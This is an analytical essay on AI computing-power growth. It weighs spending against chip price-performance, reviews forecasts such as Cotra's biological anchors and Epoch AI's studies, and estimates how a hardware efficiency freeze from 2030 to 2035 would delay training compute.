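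In H100-equivalents, by contrast, new computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With the same spending figures, that implies performance per dollar rose about 66 percent instead of 91 percent.

A split that avoids TPP is more reliable. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, spending grew 76 percent a year. If computing power in H100-equivalents grew 2.5-fold a year, performance per dollar at 8 bits rose about 42 percent a year, and spending accounts for 62 percent of the growth in computing power. Under either split, spending contributed more than the chips did.

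Neither series measures how much useful work the chips do. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. Running agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, so the capacity to run them could keep growing for a while after peak throughput levelled off.

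### How forecasts have treated a hardware limit

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as *Biological Anchors*, forecast when a developer could afford to train AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Cotra estimated the computation required and compared it with what the largest budget would buy each year. According to Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), the report assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off by 2100, after a millionfold improvement.

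That ceiling is too distant to affect forecasts for the 2030s much. A millionfold gain takes 50 years at Cotra's doubling time, while a freeze in 2030 would stop progress after a 16-fold gain. With a freeze, compute would cost four times as much in 2035 as Cotra's trend implies, and about 60,000 times as much by the end of the century.

Cotra also listed how the price of computation might fall 144-fold in about 20 years:

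3 (more efficient transistors) × 6 (chips designed for AI) × 2 × 2 × 2 (cheaper production and sale) = 144.

Two of the listed doublings depend on progress slowing, which would spread research costs and chip prices over more years. Together, all the listed factors amount to price-performance growth of 28 percent a year. Without the contribution from transistors, growth would still be 21 percent, so on this accounting an end to transistor shrinking would slow it by about a quarter.

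Other forecasters have expected slower progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The superforecasters' median price forecasts imply that the cost of computation halves every 4.1 years. At that pace, computation per dollar would grow only 2.3-fold in five years, so a freeze would prevent less progress.

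Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra's forecast came close on both spending and hardware price-performance but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. Cotra put this progress at about 30 percent a year, while later estimates from Epoch AI put it at about 200 percent. The essay adds that Moore's law "didn't end up mattering very much". That judgement assumes AI matches human abilities before hardware progress stops, so people who expect AI to take longer have little reason to rely on it.

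Forecasts that gave hardware limits a larger role have fared worse so far. In 2023, Constantin described a scenario in which slow growth in memory bandwidth limited the compute used for the largest models to at most a threefold increase by 2030. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Nesov estimates about 10^27 for the largest models of 2026, 50 times as much. Developers bought far more chips, and the memory attached to each chip improved faster than in Constantin's scenario.

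In 2024, Epoch AI asked what would physically limit the largest training run in 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip supply | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data through the model | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

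Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with power the tightest constraint and chip supply next. Packaging and memory factories limited the chip supply, not transistor size.

Hardware progress still matters in this study because more efficient chips reduce the power a training run needs. Epoch compared the 2030 run with Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose training needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large but would need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. More efficient chips reduce the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of two and longer training by a factor of three. Without the more efficient chips, the run would need about 24 gigawatts. That is more than the 1 to 5 gigawatts Epoch considered likely for a single site, but within the 2 to 45 gigawatts it thought a company could assemble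 across several sites.

A freeze starting in 2030 would not change these conclusions, because the study covers only the years up to then. Epoch's 2025 projection of the number of large models extends past 2030. In its median scenario, investment in the largest training system triples each year until it reaches $200 billion in 2030, then grows 20 percent a year as power and chips become scarce. Price-performance grows 30 percent a year throughout.

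When Epoch AI varied each assumption in turn, hardware efficiency had little effect on the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's range for hardware spanned a factor of three to ten, compared with a factor of about 300 for investment by 2030. Hardware matters much more after 2030, because its share of the growth in the largest training run, measured on a logarithmic scale, rises from about 18 percent to nearly 60 percent once investment growth slows to 20 percent a year. A freeze in hardware efficiency would then cut the annual growth of the largest run from 56 percent to 20 percent.

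### A freeze from 2030 to 2035

The cost of a freeze depends on the trend it interrupts. Over five years, price-performance would otherwise have grown by a factor of

2^(5 ÷ 2.5) = 4

if it doubled every 2.5 years, or by 1.49^5 = 7.3 at the recent rate. The table shows how much computing power the industry would buy in 2035, as a multiple of what it bought in 2030. The delay is the extra time after 2035 that buyers would need, with frozen price-performance, to reach the level they would have reached in 2035 on trend.

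| Spending growth after 2030 | Frozen | Doubling every 2.5 years | Growing 49% a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 14 | 57 | 104 | 2.6–3.8 years |
| 20% a year | 2.5 | 10 | 18 | 8–11 years |
| none | 1 | 4 | 7.3 | no recovery |

The gap in computing power is the same in every row, but the delay isn't. It equals

log(gap) ÷ log(1 + spending growth),

so buyers who raise their budgets quickly can make up for a fourfold or sevenfold loss in a few years, while buyers with flat budgets never can.

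The top row is hard to believe. If spending grew 70 percent a year from $196 billion in 2025, it would reach $2.8 trillion in 2030 and about $40 trillion in 2035, roughly a third of what the world economy now produces in a year. The middle row ends at about $7 trillion, which is enormous but more plausible.

If spending grew by 20 percent a year instead of 70, the computing power bought in 2035 would be lower by a factor of 5.7, which is between the two estimates for frozen price-performance. If spending growth slowed and price-performance also froze, buyers would get 23 to 42 times less computing power than if both trends had continued.

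These figures describe purchases in a single year. The computing power in operation would fall behind the trend more slowly, because it includes chips bought earlier in the decade. If each chip lasts five years and spending grows 20 percent a year, the installed stock in 2035 would be 2.4 to 3.6 times smaller than on trend, compared with 4 to 7 times for that year's purchases. The gap would keep widening after 2035 as owners retired the older chips.

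The result also depends on when the ceiling arrives. If price-performance froze in 2033, the median date for the final plateau in the 2022 forecast, a dollar in 2035 would buy only 1.7 to 2.2 times less compute than on trend. Price-performance could also keep improving after the FP32 plateau. If it still rose 15 percent a year after 2030, for instance through lower margins or better circuits, a dollar in 2035 would buy 2 to 3.7 times less compute than on trend.

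### The slowdown after 2028

Nesov argues that AI training systems can't keep growing as they have in the 2020s once developers reach the limit of what they can pay. The largest systems performed about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits in 2022 and should reach about 1.1 × 10^21 in 2026, growing about 3.55-fold a year. Their cost grew about 2.35-fold a year from 2024 to 2026. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would require AI to become a transformative commercial success.

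When funding stops rising, growth falls back to the rate of price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. Between 2022 and 2028, training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold. The next 2,000-fold increase would take

log(2,000) ÷ log(1.4) = 22.6 years,

which postpones it to about 2050. On this view, better price-performance contributes only a minor part of growth today but nearly all of it later. A ceiling in 2030 would therefore arrive at the worst time. If price-performance grew only 20 percent a year after 2028, the same 2,000-fold increase would take 42 years. With no growth in either factor, training systems would stop getting more powerful altogether.

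One reply to Nesov estimates compute from chip production instead of budgets. It multiplies throughput per square millimetre by the area of chips produced and by the share of those chips that one developer uses. If production grows 30 percent a year and throughput per area grows 20 percent, compute grows 1.56-fold a year and the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045. Nesov accepted that date as plausible, since budgets would probably rise somewhat after 2028. The date still depends on better chips, because the increase would take 29 years with production growth alone.

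In the same discussion, another commenter objected that spending and price-performance aren't independent. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if AI spending stopped growing, research budgets would stop growing too, and chips might hardly improve. Nesov answered that the money the industry received in the 2020s has yet to produce its full benefit, because semiconductor advances take many years. Still, the link between spending and research makes frozen price-performance and slow spending more likely to occur together than if they had separate causes.

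The slowdown could come later than 2028 for the leading AI companies, because they can take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80 percent of the total within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling its computing power, the industry would have to triple its spending each year if chips improve 30 percent a year, or quadruple it if chips don't improve.

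If a ceiling and flat budgets stopped growth in chip sales, the world's total AI computing power would still keep growing for several years. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, all the chips ever sold equal about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate. If purchases then held steady, the stock would double in about 13 months. With chips that last five years, it would level off at about 4.6 times its starting size.

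### Longer lead times

Developers could offset a ceiling by spending four to seven times as much, though money is one obstacle. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. In June of that year, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* noted that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow within months.

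Larger projects also take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that investors would expand in steps, checking the returns from each before paying for the next. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. An ordinary AI data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one or a new power plant takes two to three. At around $300 billion of investment, chipmakers would need new factories, which take four to five years. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's growth pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and the longer lead times moved that date to about 2035.

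A freeze would add to this problem because developers would need more factories and power plants to get the same computing power. By Epoch's rule, expanding four to seven times more would lengthen each step by 7 to 10 months. The rule is rough, however, and the same essay also includes increases of eight months, and perhaps only four, for each factor of ten.

Epoch acknowledged that investors might not wait for returns before starting the next project, and that builders can sometimes move much faster. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument also fits 2026 poorly so far. Epoch had assumed OpenAI's computing stock would grow 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Lead times could still slow growth later in the decade, because the longest waits apply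 to projects larger than any company has completed.

### Algorithms and AI-assisted design

Better algorithms could compensate for worse hardware. If they improve threefold a year, they make up a fourfold to sevenfold loss in 1.3 to 1.8 years. Epoch AI cites estimates of this rate from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At the lowest estimate, making up the loss takes 2.4 to 3.4 years, still less than the five years over which it builds up.

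But researchers need computing power to find those improvements. A commenter who broadly agreed with Nesov guessed that if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. Slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, though by less, so better algorithms can only partly replace better chips.

Nesov also doubts that algorithmic gains accumulate the way hardware gains do. Many of them, Nesov argues, apply only to the methods in use at the time and become irrelevant a few years later, while cheaper computation helps with everything. Similarly, a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after hasn't grown a thousand times as much fruit. Another reader replied that major improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's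 language models, have kept working at larger scales. If Nesov is right, a long freeze in price-performance would do more damage than a comparison of annual growth rates suggests.

AI systems could also help to design chips or build factories, which would raise the ceiling. Human engineers doubled the FP16 throughput per transistor of NVIDIA's chips once in the nine years from the V100 to Rubin. If transistors no longer got smaller or cheaper and margins stayed the same, AI-assisted design would have to double throughput per transistor every 2.5 years to keep price-performance on its long-run trend.
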